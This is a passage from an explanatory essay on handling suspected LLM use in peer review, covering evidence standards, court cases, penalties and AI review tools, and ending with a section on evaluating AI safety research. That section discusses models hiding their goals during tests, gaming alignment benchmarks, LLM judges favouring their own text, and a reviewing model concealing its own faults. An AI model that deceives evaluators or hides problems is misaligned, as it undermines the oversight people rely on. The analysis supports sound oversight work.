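The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, which has to show misconduct on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). German courts also put the burden on the institution but allow prima facie proof. The institution first has to show facts that, in general experience, typically indicate cheating. The accused then has to show that another explanation is a serious possibility. If the evidence doesn't meet this test and remains inconclusive under the ordinary rules, the institution loses, as a higher court in Lower Saxony held in a 2024 judgment that Schwarz quotes.

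This second stage can put most of the practical burden on the accused. The Munich applicant said he had no AI tool and had written the essay alone, and pointed to his excellent English and grades. The court replied that good English didn't explain why only some passages were good, and noted that he hadn't produced file versions or records of his research. NeurIPS went further by requiring some authors to supply a revision history or lose their paper.

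"More likely than not" is also a low standard for a serious punishment. In the earlier example of a conference with few violations, 61% of the flagged reviews broke the rule, so every flag would have met this standard, including the 930 that were wrong.

A stricter standard can be worked out from the harm of each kind of mistake. Let H be the harm of punishing someone innocent and B the benefit of punishing someone guilty. If p is the probability of guilt, punishment does more good than harm only if

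p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + B)

If H and B are equal, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly rejecting a paper does nine times as much harm as rightly rejecting one does good, the threshold is 90%. Nobody can measure H and B exactly, but the formula shows why a warning can rest on weaker evidence than a desk rejection.

### Drafts, file histories and proving a negative

A rough draft with the same criticisms as the final review is good evidence that the reviewer supplied the content. Notes in the reviewer's first language or comments on a copy of the paper can also show this, and a file history may show the text growing over several days. If the reviewer is accused of using an LLM for more than polishing, a chat log is even better evidence because it contains what the reviewer asked the LLM to do.

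This evidence can mislead, though. A dishonest reviewer can fake a draft, and an honest one may have written in one program and pasted the text into another, leaving a history with a single large insertion. The OIA therefore advises universities to explain what they think a file's metadata shows and let the student respond.

A missing draft is weak evidence of a violation because many people type reviews straight into a web form. Suppose 30% of honest reviewers can produce a convincing draft and 10% of violators can fake one. Before anyone asks for a draft, the probability that a flagged review is a violation is 61%. If the reviewer has no draft, the odds of a violation are multiplied by 0.9/0.7, and the probability rises to 67%. If the reviewer produces one, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.3, and the probability drops to 34%. These percentages are invented, but whenever most honest reviewers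 keep no drafts, finding a draft changes the odds more than not finding one.

Reviewers who used no AI have the hardest time proving it, because they have no chat log to show and a draft can't prove that they never opened a chatbot. Organisers can instead ask the reviewer to explain a criticism in more detail or say which part of the paper prompted it. If the reviewer can, they probably understood the point, though they may have studied it since. If they can't, the organisers have a good reason to discount that criticism but still no proof of AI use.

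### The decision and the appeal

The clearest example of a badly made decision comes from Adelphi University in New York state. A professor gave Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, a zero on an essay after Turnitin rated it 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

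In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a state court annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to remove it from his record. After the finding, the professor had emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The court held that this email undermined the accusation. It also found that Adelphi hadn't allowed Newby an adviser of his choice, hadn't considered the other detectors' results, and had let the official who issued the finding rule on the appeal.

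Adelphi argued that the professor had also relied on the essay's content and ten years of experience, according to Newsday. The court didn't decide whether Turnitin was reliable or whether Newby had used AI, and it didn't examine the reliability of his own detector results. One of those results came from ZeroGPT, which was among the detectors that did badly on non-native writers in 2023. The Munich court gave no weight to a clean result from a second detector because it considered the examiners' judgement decisive. A venue should record conflicting results and explain how it interpreted them, but it shouldn't settle a case by counting the detectors on each side.

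Newby went to court even though his only punishment beyond the grade was a workshop. A venue can't assume that reviewers will accept a misconduct finding just because the penalty is light.

American courts are usually reluctant to overturn universities' disciplinary decisions, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, after faculty said his exam answers showed signs of AI use. He denies it and calls the expulsion "a death penalty". The exam instructions explicitly banned AI tools, and a faculty committee reviewed his answers, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) reports that a state appeals court also upheld the expulsion in February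 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported it. Courts mainly check whether the institution had reasonable grounds and followed its own rules, so the university's victory doesn't prove that the accusation was true.

Decision-makers should write down their reasons, including why a milder measure wouldn't have been enough. One postgraduate got a new hearing over supposedly hallucinated references after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator criticised the lack of detailed reasoning, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The student said they had recorded the references incorrectly.

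The published count should include flags, inquiries, findings, appeals and reversals. A venue that makes 200 findings and reverses 10 on appeal knows that at least 5% were unsound. The true share may be much higher, because some innocent people won't appeal. A journal with only two or three cases a year can combine several years so that readers can't identify anyone.

### Penalties that fall on co-authors

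Co-authors on 497 papers lost their chance at the conference because of ICML's 2026 penalties. Under ICML's rules, even violators who aren't reciprocal reviewers can have all their papers rejected.

The argument from deterrence is that conferences have little else to threaten unpaid reviewers with. If they catch fewer than one violator in five, a mild penalty will deter few people. Co-authors can also press a careless colleague to review properly, and senior authors will be more careful about whom they name as the reviewer.

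The reciprocity argument is that a paper's authors owe the conference reviews in return for the reviews they receive. If the reviewer they nominated submits an LLM's work, they haven't met that obligation. This is a good reason to penalise that paper, but not the reviewer's other papers, whose authors may have supplied good reviewers.

The main objection to rejecting a reviewer's own papers as a penalty is that co-authors can't supervise the review. Confidentiality rules forbid the reviewer to show them the paper under review, and they normally never see what the reviewer submits. A student about to apply for jobs may lose their only finished paper because of something a co-author did alone. The penalty also depends on how many papers the reviewer happens to have submitted, so the same offence may lead to one rejection or six.

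Mistakes also become more harmful. If organisers wrongly find a reviewer guilty who has three papers, with four different co-authors on each, they punish 13 innocent people. Such a penalty should require stronger proof because H is larger.

Venues could instead bar the violator from submitting for a year, or let the co-authors keep their paper if they find a qualified replacement to review the same number of papers. The replacement would make up the missing reviews, and having to find one would be enough trouble to discourage carelessness. Late in the process there may be no papers left to review, so the replacement might have to review for the next conference.

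ICML says that program chairs, its integrity chair or an oversight committee will investigate suspected misconduct. Its published ethics rules don't set out any notice, right of reply or appeal. They allow ICML to give violators' names to other conferences and journals that ask, so a mistaken finding could affect someone at other venues for years. A venue that shares names should tell the recipients if it later reverses a finding.

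### Accusing people in public

Authors who receive a bad review may want to post it online with a detector score. At a venue with public reviews, this reveals nothing confidential, and discussing a false claim in a review can be useful. But readers can't tell from the score whether the reviewer broke the venue's rule. The score may also depend on which detector the author picked, as it did for many reviews in Gusev's comparison.

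Anonymity protects reviewers less than it seems to. After the OpenReview leak at ICLR 2026, readers might have linked earlier public accusations of cheating to named reviewers, who couldn't reply without confirming that they wrote the reviews.

Organisers should keep individual scores private and ask authors to send the area chair their complaints and the specific errors they found. Authors will be more willing to do this if somebody tells them the outcome. An answer such as "we checked the review and gave less weight to its second criticism" gives the author the information that matters without revealing anything about the reviewer.

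### One polished review under two policies

Suppose a reviewer whose first language is Portuguese reads a paper closely and writes 400 words in rough English. Her draft makes three criticisms, one of them about an error in a proof. She pastes the draft, but not the manuscript, into a chatbot and asks it to improve the English. Pangram labels the result "AI", and the authors complain that it reads like ChatGPT.

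The area chair finds that the reviewer accepted a no-LLM policy, which forbids any LLM use except in spelling and grammar checkers. The review contains no hidden phrases because the chatbot never received the paper. The chair sends her the evidence, and she explains what she did and attaches the draft. The draft shows that the opinions are hers, but by her own account she broke the rule.

The organisers could sensibly warn the reviewer and ask her to replace the polished review with her draft. The area chair should still consider her criticism of the proof, which does contain an error. If the organisers rejected her paper, she would get the same penalty as someone who had an LLM write five reviews from scratch, and other reviewers would learn to deny using LLMs. If she had denied using one, Pangram's label would still be strong evidence under this policy, since Pangram hardly ever flags unaided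 writing. The label might justify a warning, but without other evidence the organisers shouldn't remove her as a reviewer or reject her paper.

Under a polishing-only policy, the label is much weaker evidence, because Pangram gives it to about 3% of reviews polished within the rules. The area chair compares the draft with the submitted review, finds the same three criticisms in both and closes the case. The venue counts the label as a false alarm, and the authors learn that the review stands.

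The result changes if the polished review contains a fourth criticism that isn't in the draft, such as a demand for another experiment, and the reviewer says she didn't notice it. She has broken the rule by submitting content from an LLM, but probably through carelessness. The area chair can delete the fourth criticism, keep the other three and remind her to reread the text next time.

If she typed her draft straight into the chatbot and has deleted the conversation, the area chair can ask her to explain the error in the proof. A good explanation would support her account, and a poor one would be a reason to check the criticism more carefully. Even if her explanation were poor, the organisers couldn't show that she used the chatbot for anything the policy forbade, so they would have to close the case without a finding.

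## Improving reviews without policing tools

Organisers can try to improve reviews even when they can't tell how reviewers wrote them. Some measures help reviewers with their writing, some add a second reading of the paper, and some change how much reviewing people do and what they gain from doing it well.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated feedback on reviews | Vague or rude comments | About 50 cents a review |
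| Labelled AI review beside the human ones | Errors that people miss | Under $1 a paper, and more text to read |
| LLM supplied and logged by the venue | Leaks to public chatbots, unknown uses | Running the tool and protecting the logs |
| Disclosure form | Chairs not knowing what AI contributed | A few minutes a review, possible stigma |
| Area chairs' ratings of reviews | Bad reviews that go unnoticed | Dozens of extra judgements per area chair |
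| Public reviews | Reviews that no outsider can check | Public criticism of unfinished work |
| Rewards and mild penalties | Little reason to review well | Money, and reviewers who aim for the reward |
| Fewer papers per reviewer | Rushed reviews | Thousands more reviewers |
| Limits on submissions | More papers than reviewers can read | Good papers that authors can't submit |

Only automated feedback has results from a large randomised trial in which the organisers changed the measure itself and compared the outcomes.

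### Feedback on a submitted review

ICLR ran that trial in late 2024, on reviews for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system that looked for three problems: vague or unjustified comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two LLMs each drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The suggestions then had to pass automatic tests, including one that checked that they didn't simply repeat what the reviewer had written.

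Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it. Authors and area chairs never saw it. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After feedback that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. That gave 22,467 eligible reviews and 22,364 controls. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the eligible reviews and classified most of the others as already good enough.

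| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average growth in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not a significant difference) |

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group, so the feedback raised the revision rate by about 17 percentage points. The acceptance rate did not change, which fits the aim described in ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* of improving the discussion rather than arguing for or against papers.

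Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the figure describes the feedback at its most effective. The revised versions were also usually longer, and raters tend to favor longer reviews regardless of content.

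The trial did not measure whether the criticisms were correct, whether reviewers noticed more flaws, or whether ICLR made better decisions. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Most of its suggestions were requests for more detail, which a reviewer can add to a false criticism without correcting it.

Feedback can also supply part of a review's content. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new ideas, but in one of their examples, the LLM wrote two questions that a reviewer pasted into the review word for word. The reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification, and the feedback offered sample questions about extending the method to other tasks. ICML's permissive policy forbids reviewers to get questions for the authors from an LLM, so a venue with such a rule should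 make sure its feedback tool doesn't supply them.

Reviewers' opinions of the tool were lukewarm. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback. On a scale of 1 to 7, respondents rated its relevance 4.51 and their willingness to use it again 4.49, both slightly above neutral. Their ratings of its usefulness (4.24) and constructiveness (3.88) were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The survey probably overrepresented people who liked the tool, since 57% of respondents said they had revised their reviews, about twice the share in the trial.

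ACL Rolling Review has a more limited tool, REVAS, which takes only the weaknesses section of a draft review as input, not the paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) explains that it checks whether comments are specific, verifiable and helpful. It also flags ten stock objections, such as calling a method too simple or a topic too niche. REVAS runs on a university's own computers, so no company receives the text. In March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved after editing, as measured by REVAS itself. The organisers plan a better test of whether authors complain less about the reviews they receive. Since REVAS can't compare a comment with the manuscript, it could pass a precise, polite criticism of an experiment that doesn't exist.

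### A labelled AI review for every paper

AAAI went further and added a complete AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. OpenAI, whose model wrote the reviews, donated the computing credits.

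The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. This process caught 64% of the errors planted in papers, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Everyone could see which review came from the AI. That review contained no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace any of the human reviewers.

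The organisers then invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews did better than human ones at identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49). They did worse at keeping minor issues in proportion (0.38) and at avoiding technical errors of their own (0.22). In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

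These comparisons probably favour the AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and authors tend to give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection. The human reviews came with scores, while the AI reviews made no recommendation. Biswas and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs, which is consistent with some authors resenting their scores. Respondents also knew which reviews were the AI's, and many found them too long.

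Reviewers and chairs saw AI and human reviews as complementary. Of those who answered, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Because every paper received an AI review, AAAI had no comparison group and can't show whether the AI reviews led to better decisions.

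AAAI sensibly left scores out of its AI reviews. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 language-technology conference. Four of the models recommended accepting nearly all the papers and the other two about two-thirds, while the conference accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. A venue that copies AAAI should also hide the AI review until the human reviewers have submitted theirs, because otherwise several of them may repeat its points.

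ICML asked reviewers and chairs whether it should try something similar. Of the 1,457 who answered, 53.9% supported some form of pilot, 29.9% opposed fully automated reviews and 16.1% were unsure. Kim and colleagues report that the supporters were split between an optional service for authors (31.7% of all respondents) and AI reviews for every submission, as at AAAI (22.2%).

### Experiments at EMNLP, NeurIPS and CHI

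EMNLP 2026's *Call for Main Conference Papers* let authors opt in to AI reviews that would play no part in decisions. The organisers would run open models on their own computers or use commercial models whose providers keep no data. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes an anonymous survey comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews by different AI tools. Authors are well placed to spot factual errors about their own papers but are less reliable judges of whether a criticism is fair. Those who opt in may already like AI.

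In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns each participating reviewer, for each paper, to work without an LLM, with a built-in LLM and little guidance, or with the same LLM and more structured guidance. Both reviewers and authors must consent. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in. The system logs everything reviewers type and everything the LLM answers, with random codes in place of names.

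The NeurIPS design improves on ICML's experiment by recording what reviewers do with the LLM it supplies. ICML randomised the rule and then had to guess who obeyed it. Reviewers in the NeurIPS unassisted group may still use a private chatbot, however. The EMNLP and NeurIPS descriptions are both plans and contain no results.

An LLM supplied by the venue solves the confidentiality problem for reviewers who use it, and gives everyone the same tool whether or not they can afford a subscription. Respondents at ICML suggested adding a set of approved prompts, which would spare reviewers from guessing which uses are allowed. But reviewers may not switch to the venue's tool. Kim and colleagues cite a workplace study in which employees preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their employer had approved. A venue would therefore need to provide a tool at least as good as the chatbots its reviewers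 already use, and keep upgrading it.

CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is automating some of the work around reviews, while people make every decision about a paper. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe one tool that checks whether submissions are complete, one that helps match papers to reviewers, and one that helps chairs decide which papers to reject without review. They also developed a tool that assesses papers against a rubric, but are not using it in the 2027 process.

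Cox and colleagues argue that the tools should be compared with existing human review, in which people miss things and organisers match papers badly. They acknowledge that a human in the loop isn't enough of a safeguard unless it is clear what that person should do when they disagree with the software. They plan to report on the tools after the conference. Better matching of reviewers to papers could help reviews more than any writing aid, since more than half of the reviewers in Bogner and Verdecchia's survey said they got papers too far from their expertise.

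AI can also help before a paper reaches a reviewer. In 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool before they submitted. ICML quotes satisfied users and says that authors fixed gaps in their theory and ran new experiments. If so, reviewers had fewer errors to find, but praise from users doesn't measure how many fewer.

### Forms, ratings and public reviews

Disclosure forms differ in who sees the answers. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers about AI tools and shows authors the answer, while ICLR won't show authors the original drafts it collects for 2027. Showing authors the answer gives them useful information but also gives reviewers a reason to hide any use that authors might resent. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people about AI at work, in which over half said they had concealed their AI use and presented AI output as their own. There is no comparable evidence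 on whether disclosure makes reviews better. A venue could find out by randomly varying whether authors see the answers.

Area chairs' ratings can identify bad reviews whatever the cause, but they take time. With about 14 papers each and nearly four reviews per paper, an ICML area chair would have more than 50 reviews to rate, and many skipped some. Of the 940 papers compared that were reviewed under both policies, only 560 had ratings for both kinds of review. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, more than twice the gap between the two policies. A venue that gives awards based on these ratings may end up rewarding length.

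Publishing reviews lets outsiders check them. Respondents to a survey of over 2,000 machine-learning researchers, also cited by Kim and colleagues, thought this could deter both AI-generated reviews and careless AI-written papers. But Pangram's 21% figure for ICLR 2026, where all reviews were public, suggests that publication doesn't deter AI-generated reviews much. Reviewers stay anonymous, so a bad public review does them little harm. So far, publishing reviews has most clearly benefited research, since many of the studies of AI use in reviewing rely on ICLR's public reviews.

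### Rewards, workloads and submission limits

ICML gave its top reviewers awards and free registration in 2026. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* offers recognition and a chance of free virtual registration. It also bars "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting in the next cycle. These include people who miss deadlines without warning or write extremely terse reviews, so organisers can often apply the penalty without having to prove that a reviewer used AI.

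NeurIPS is trying a milder penalty on area chairs. Under its *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), area chairs who are also authors can't see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished their meta-reviews, and neither can their co-authors. The measure is easy to carry out and much safer than desk rejection, because organisers can undo a mistake by releasing the reviews. But it rewards area chairs for finishing, which they can do quickly by having an LLM write the meta-reviews.

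None of these schemes comes with evidence that reviews improved. When researchers asked 307 CHI reviewers why they reviewed, the main reasons were to encourage good research, give back to the community and learn about new work. Free registration doesn't serve those motives, but sending reviewers papers they want to read might.

ICML respondents most often recommended giving reviewers fewer papers and matching them better. The cost of lighter loads follows from simple arithmetic:

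papers per reviewer = (submissions × reviews per paper) / reviewers

ICML's main track had 23,918 papers and 17,310 reviewers. Each paper received about 3.8 reviews, so reviewers handled an average of 5.2 papers each. To reduce that to four, ICML would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers or 5,700 fewer papers. Asking for three reviews per paper would have reduced the load to 4.1, but fewer people would have had a chance to notice flaws in each paper. Recruiting more reviewers would probably mean accepting less experienced ones. A conference could test whether lighter loads improve reviews enough to justify these drawbacks by randomly giving some reviewers four papers and others six, then having experts check a sample of their criticisms.

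When submissions outgrow the pool of reviewers, each reviewer's load rises. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) received about 17,000 papers in May 2026. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, ARR reported that many authors were upset to be assigned more reviews than they had said they could do. The limit they had entered applied only to voluntary reviewing, not to the reviews authors were required to do.

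From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review limits each person to 20 submissions, and to five as first or joint first author. Authors must also nominate someone to review or chair in support of each submission. The cap of 20 affects only extremely prolific people, so the first-author limit and the reviewer requirement will probably matter more. ACL Rolling Review says 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Some of these were presumably spam, and others were by students with no senior co-author who could review on their behalf. A venue that adopts the reviewer requirement needs to exempt those students, or it will turn away newcomers along with the spam.

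### When an empty review looks good

The main objection to judging reviews by their content is that LLMs are very good at writing text that looks like a careful review. An area chair with 50 reviews to read may approve a fluent one with a tidy summary and five plausible weaknesses, even though it could be written without understanding the paper. If organisers stop asking how reviewers work and can't recognise an empty review, they have no other safeguard against it.

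One way to improve reviews is to make each criticism easy to check. The review form can have reviewers give the page, equation or sentence that a major criticism refers to, and say what would resolve it. A reviewer who says the work isn't new has to name the earlier paper. This won't reveal who used AI, since LLMs cite figures and sections more readily than people do. But an area chair can check a claim about equation 4 in a few minutes, while checking "the theory lacks rigour" could take hours.

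Area chairs don't have to check everything. Suppose a review makes six criticisms and two are false. If the chair checks one at random, the chance of finding a false one is 33%. If the chair checks two, it is:

1 − (4/6 × 3/5) = 60%

Two five-minute checks on each of 53 reviews would take almost nine hours, which is a lot for a volunteer. A venue could instead check a random quarter of the reviews and tell reviewers beforehand that it will.

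Conferences can also make reviewers defend their claims. When authors dispute a criticism, the area chair can ask the reviewer to explain it in the discussion. In the ICML survey, 83% of reviewers who had used LLMs said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and a follow-up question tests whether they can defend those claims. Written answers are a weaker test, because a reviewer can paste the question into a chatbot. Among ICML reviewers under the permissive policy, 15% had used an LLM to understand, evaluate or respond to authors' rebuttals. A ten-minute call would be harder to fake, but it would have to protect the reviewer's anonymity, and a large conference could arrange calls only for borderline papers with a disputed review.

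Authors are good at finding errors in negative reviews because they know the paper and want to refute the criticism, but they have no reason to dispute undeserved praise. AI-assisted reviews at ICLR tended to be slightly more generous than human ones, so a system that relies on authors' complaints will miss many of the empty reviews that most help weak papers get accepted. Area chairs therefore need to question some favourable reviews themselves, for example by asking which experiment convinced the reviewer and why.

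## Evaluating AI safety research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it concerns alignment, which means making systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much safety research is ordinary machine learning, so the evidence from ICML and ICLR applies to it directly. The rest includes philosophical arguments, forecasts and companies' reports on their own models, and people often judge these outside journals and conferences.

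### Who judges safety research

The founders of the Alignment journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, call peer review in alignment "particularly fragmented" and criticise every existing venue. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, while machine-learning conferences have rushed reviewers and favour short-term gains in capability. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Preprints and forum posts appear fastest, but only the most popular ones reliably get deep expert scrutiny. The founders have an interest in making the alternatives look bad, but conference reviewers also report being rushed.

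Grant panels decide which projects get funded, so a careless review can keep a project from starting. Outside evaluators also review AI companies' safety reports, sometimes using evidence that the public never sees.

### Forum rules on AI-written text

Much alignment writing first appears on LessWrong, a forum that requires authors to put "LLM output" in marked blocks. The term covers text an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or a person's own account of facts and arguments found with an LLM's help. A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those that score above a threshold. This used to apply mainly to new users, but LessWrong extended it to established ones and said it would lower the threshold. In the comments, a moderator mentioned Pangram scores and whether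 a text "smells like LLM" as guides.

The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for alignment researchers. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so the same rule presumably covers them.

LessWrong's moderators justify the rule by treating a post as testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and may ask why the author is so confident of a claim. If an LLM added the claim while tidying the prose, the author may have no answer. The same argument applies to reviews, because an editor learns something from "I found this step unconvincing" only if a person was unconvinced.

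Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a draft, has Gemini turn the recording into text in his style, and edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, and one noted that all four he had linked scored 0.0 on the site's detector. They also explained what the posted rule had not made clear, that an LLM may suggest changes to scattered sentences or reorder sections but may not rewrite several sentences in a row.

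The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement that also carries AI safety work, first relied on users to disclose their AI use. Some users wrote disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, announced that from July the site would instead scan all posts and label each one with its level of AI writing. The moderators had found the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate", though this was an impression rather than a measured error rate. But a wrong label does less harm than a wrong rejection, because people can still read the post.

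The Alignment journal plans to let authors, reviewers and editors use AI freely. Under its draft rules, they remain responsible for everything they write, and reviewers must declare AI use by ticking a box that everyone in the review discussion can see. Editors will probably get detector scores for submissions, because the founders find that obviously AI-written text tends to be poor. A high score would prompt an editor to look more closely but would not be grounds for rejection. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

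### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, assessed the danger from misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic divided its case into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It supported another claim, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, with four arguments, including one from experience with earlier models.

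METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

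The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

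METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about models automating research and development (R&D), including AI research itself.

| METR review | What the reviewers had that the public lacked | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated R&D | Some non-public material | The February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low, but the report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
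| November 2026, automated R&D | The internal report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The May row comes from METR (2026) and the November row from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public and private versions of Anthropic's report show how much access can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

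METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to trust its judgement, much as readers of a journal trust its anonymous reviewers.

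*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it can disagree in public, but they don't show how it would act if a harsher finding might lead Anthropic to revoke that access. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

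### Arguments that no experiment settles

A paper might argue that a sufficiently capable model would hide its real goals during tests. Testing today's models can't resolve this, since a model that hid its goals well would pass. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

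Reviewers of an AI safety paper that relies on argument have to decide whether its premises are plausible and its conclusion follows. AAAI's AI reviews were better at finding technical errors than at judging novelty and significance. The NeurIPS position-paper track, which also reviews arguments, responded to AI-written submissions with mass rejections, but the issue there was who wrote the papers, not how well they were reviewed.

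Some evidence points the other way. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compared LLM and human ratings on a few dozen papers. According to the Alignment journal, the strongest models' overall ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. The results are very preliminary, and similar ratings don't show that a model followed the argument.

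Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) propose having the author and reviewer try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that judging a dispute after both sides have made their case is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. They tried this on a paper that ICLR 2025 had rejected. An arbitrator could settle whether a reviewer had misread a theorem, but it would only add another opinion if the two sides disagreed about a premise nobody can test. None of this evidence comes from reviews of safety research.

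### Models that assess their own faults

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had LLMs rate news summaries. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good, and the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges also favour models similar to themselves.

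An author who drafts a paper with the same LLM that a reviewer uses might therefore get a better review. But neither study tested whether an LLM is lenient towards research on its own faults or those of its maker's other products. A venue could test this cheaply by replacing "Claude" with "Gemini" throughout a manuscript, adjusting other identifying details, and comparing several models' reviews of both versions.

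Anthropic has already had a model assess work of this kind. For the August report, it let its model Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model began by stating the conflict of interest, and the review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's October reviewers, by contrast, had only the report.

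A clean review is weaker evidence when the reviewer is unlikely to report the kind of problem that might be present. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a report omits something serious. If a reviewer who would notice such an omission 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the omission concerns the reviewing model's own tendency to conceal problems, the model might report it only 10% of the time, and a clean review would lower the chance only to about 9%. A conflicted model's approval therefore counts for little, though its criticisms are still worth checking.

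### Reviewers who share blind spots

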